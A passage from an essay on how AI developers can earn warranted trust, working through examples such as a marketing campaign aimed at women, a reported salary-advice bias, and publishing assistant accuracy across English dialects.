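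The test applies to a developer's policy, not to each statement it makes. A developer may correct a false rumour that it passes users' messages to immigration officials, even though the correction can only raise trust. It passes the test if its policy is to tell users who receives their messages and it would have followed that policy had the rumour been true. For test results, the developer has to commit to publishing before it knows what they are, because otherwise it could publish only the good ones.

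### A campaign aimed at women

A developer might read that women trust information from AI less than men do. It might then pay for advertisements that show women using its assistant to plan budgets and understand medical letters, with a slogan about confidence.

This fails the test, because the company could run the same advertisements if the assistant gave women worse answers. It may also fail to address women's objections, since a well-planned budget doesn't settle worries about jobs or an uncertain future. Many of the people the campaign targets already use chatbots and can judge them from their own experience.

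Most tests have found little difference in the accuracy of answers to men and women, but leading models have recommended lower salary targets to female job candidates than to male ones. A woman who followed the campaign's slogan when negotiating her pay could therefore ask for too little.

In a better campaign, the developer would give women results for particular tasks. It might report that the assistant explained medical letters equally well for women and men, but suggested lower salaries when told the candidate was a woman. While fixing the fault, the developer could advise users to leave their gender out of salary questions and compare the answers with published pay data. Women would then have reason to trust the assistant more with letters and less with salaries, so this version passes the test.

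The developer should also ask whether to aim the campaign at women at all. Men also need to know which tasks the assistant does badly, and they may need to know more urgently if they are the ones who trust it too much.

### Publishing accuracy by dialect

Suppose a developer promises to publish its assistant's accuracy in several varieties of English every time it releases a new model. This promise passes the test, because a bad result for one variety would give its speakers a reason to trust the assistant less. It also gives the developer an incentive to improve, which is the other purpose O'Neill wants accountability to serve.

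The figures could still mislead people. Suppose the assistant is right 84 percent of the time in standard English and 76 percent in African American English. A headline might report that it works worse for Black users, and a Black woman who writes to it in standard English could wrongly conclude that the lower figure applies to her. Someone who writes in the dialect could stop using the assistant even if it is more accurate than whatever she would use instead.

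Developers should publish people's accuracy with and without the assistant side by side, along with examples of the kinds of writing they tested, so that users can recognise their own kind. An outside body should write new, realistic questions for each release, because a company could train its model to do well on a fixed set without making it more useful to anyone.

Before publishing, the developer could show the figures to a few hundred speakers of each dialect and see which of the assistant's answers they accept. If they reject more wrong answers and keep accepting the right ones, the figures are helping. If they accept fewer of both, the page needs rewriting, even if every number on it is correct.
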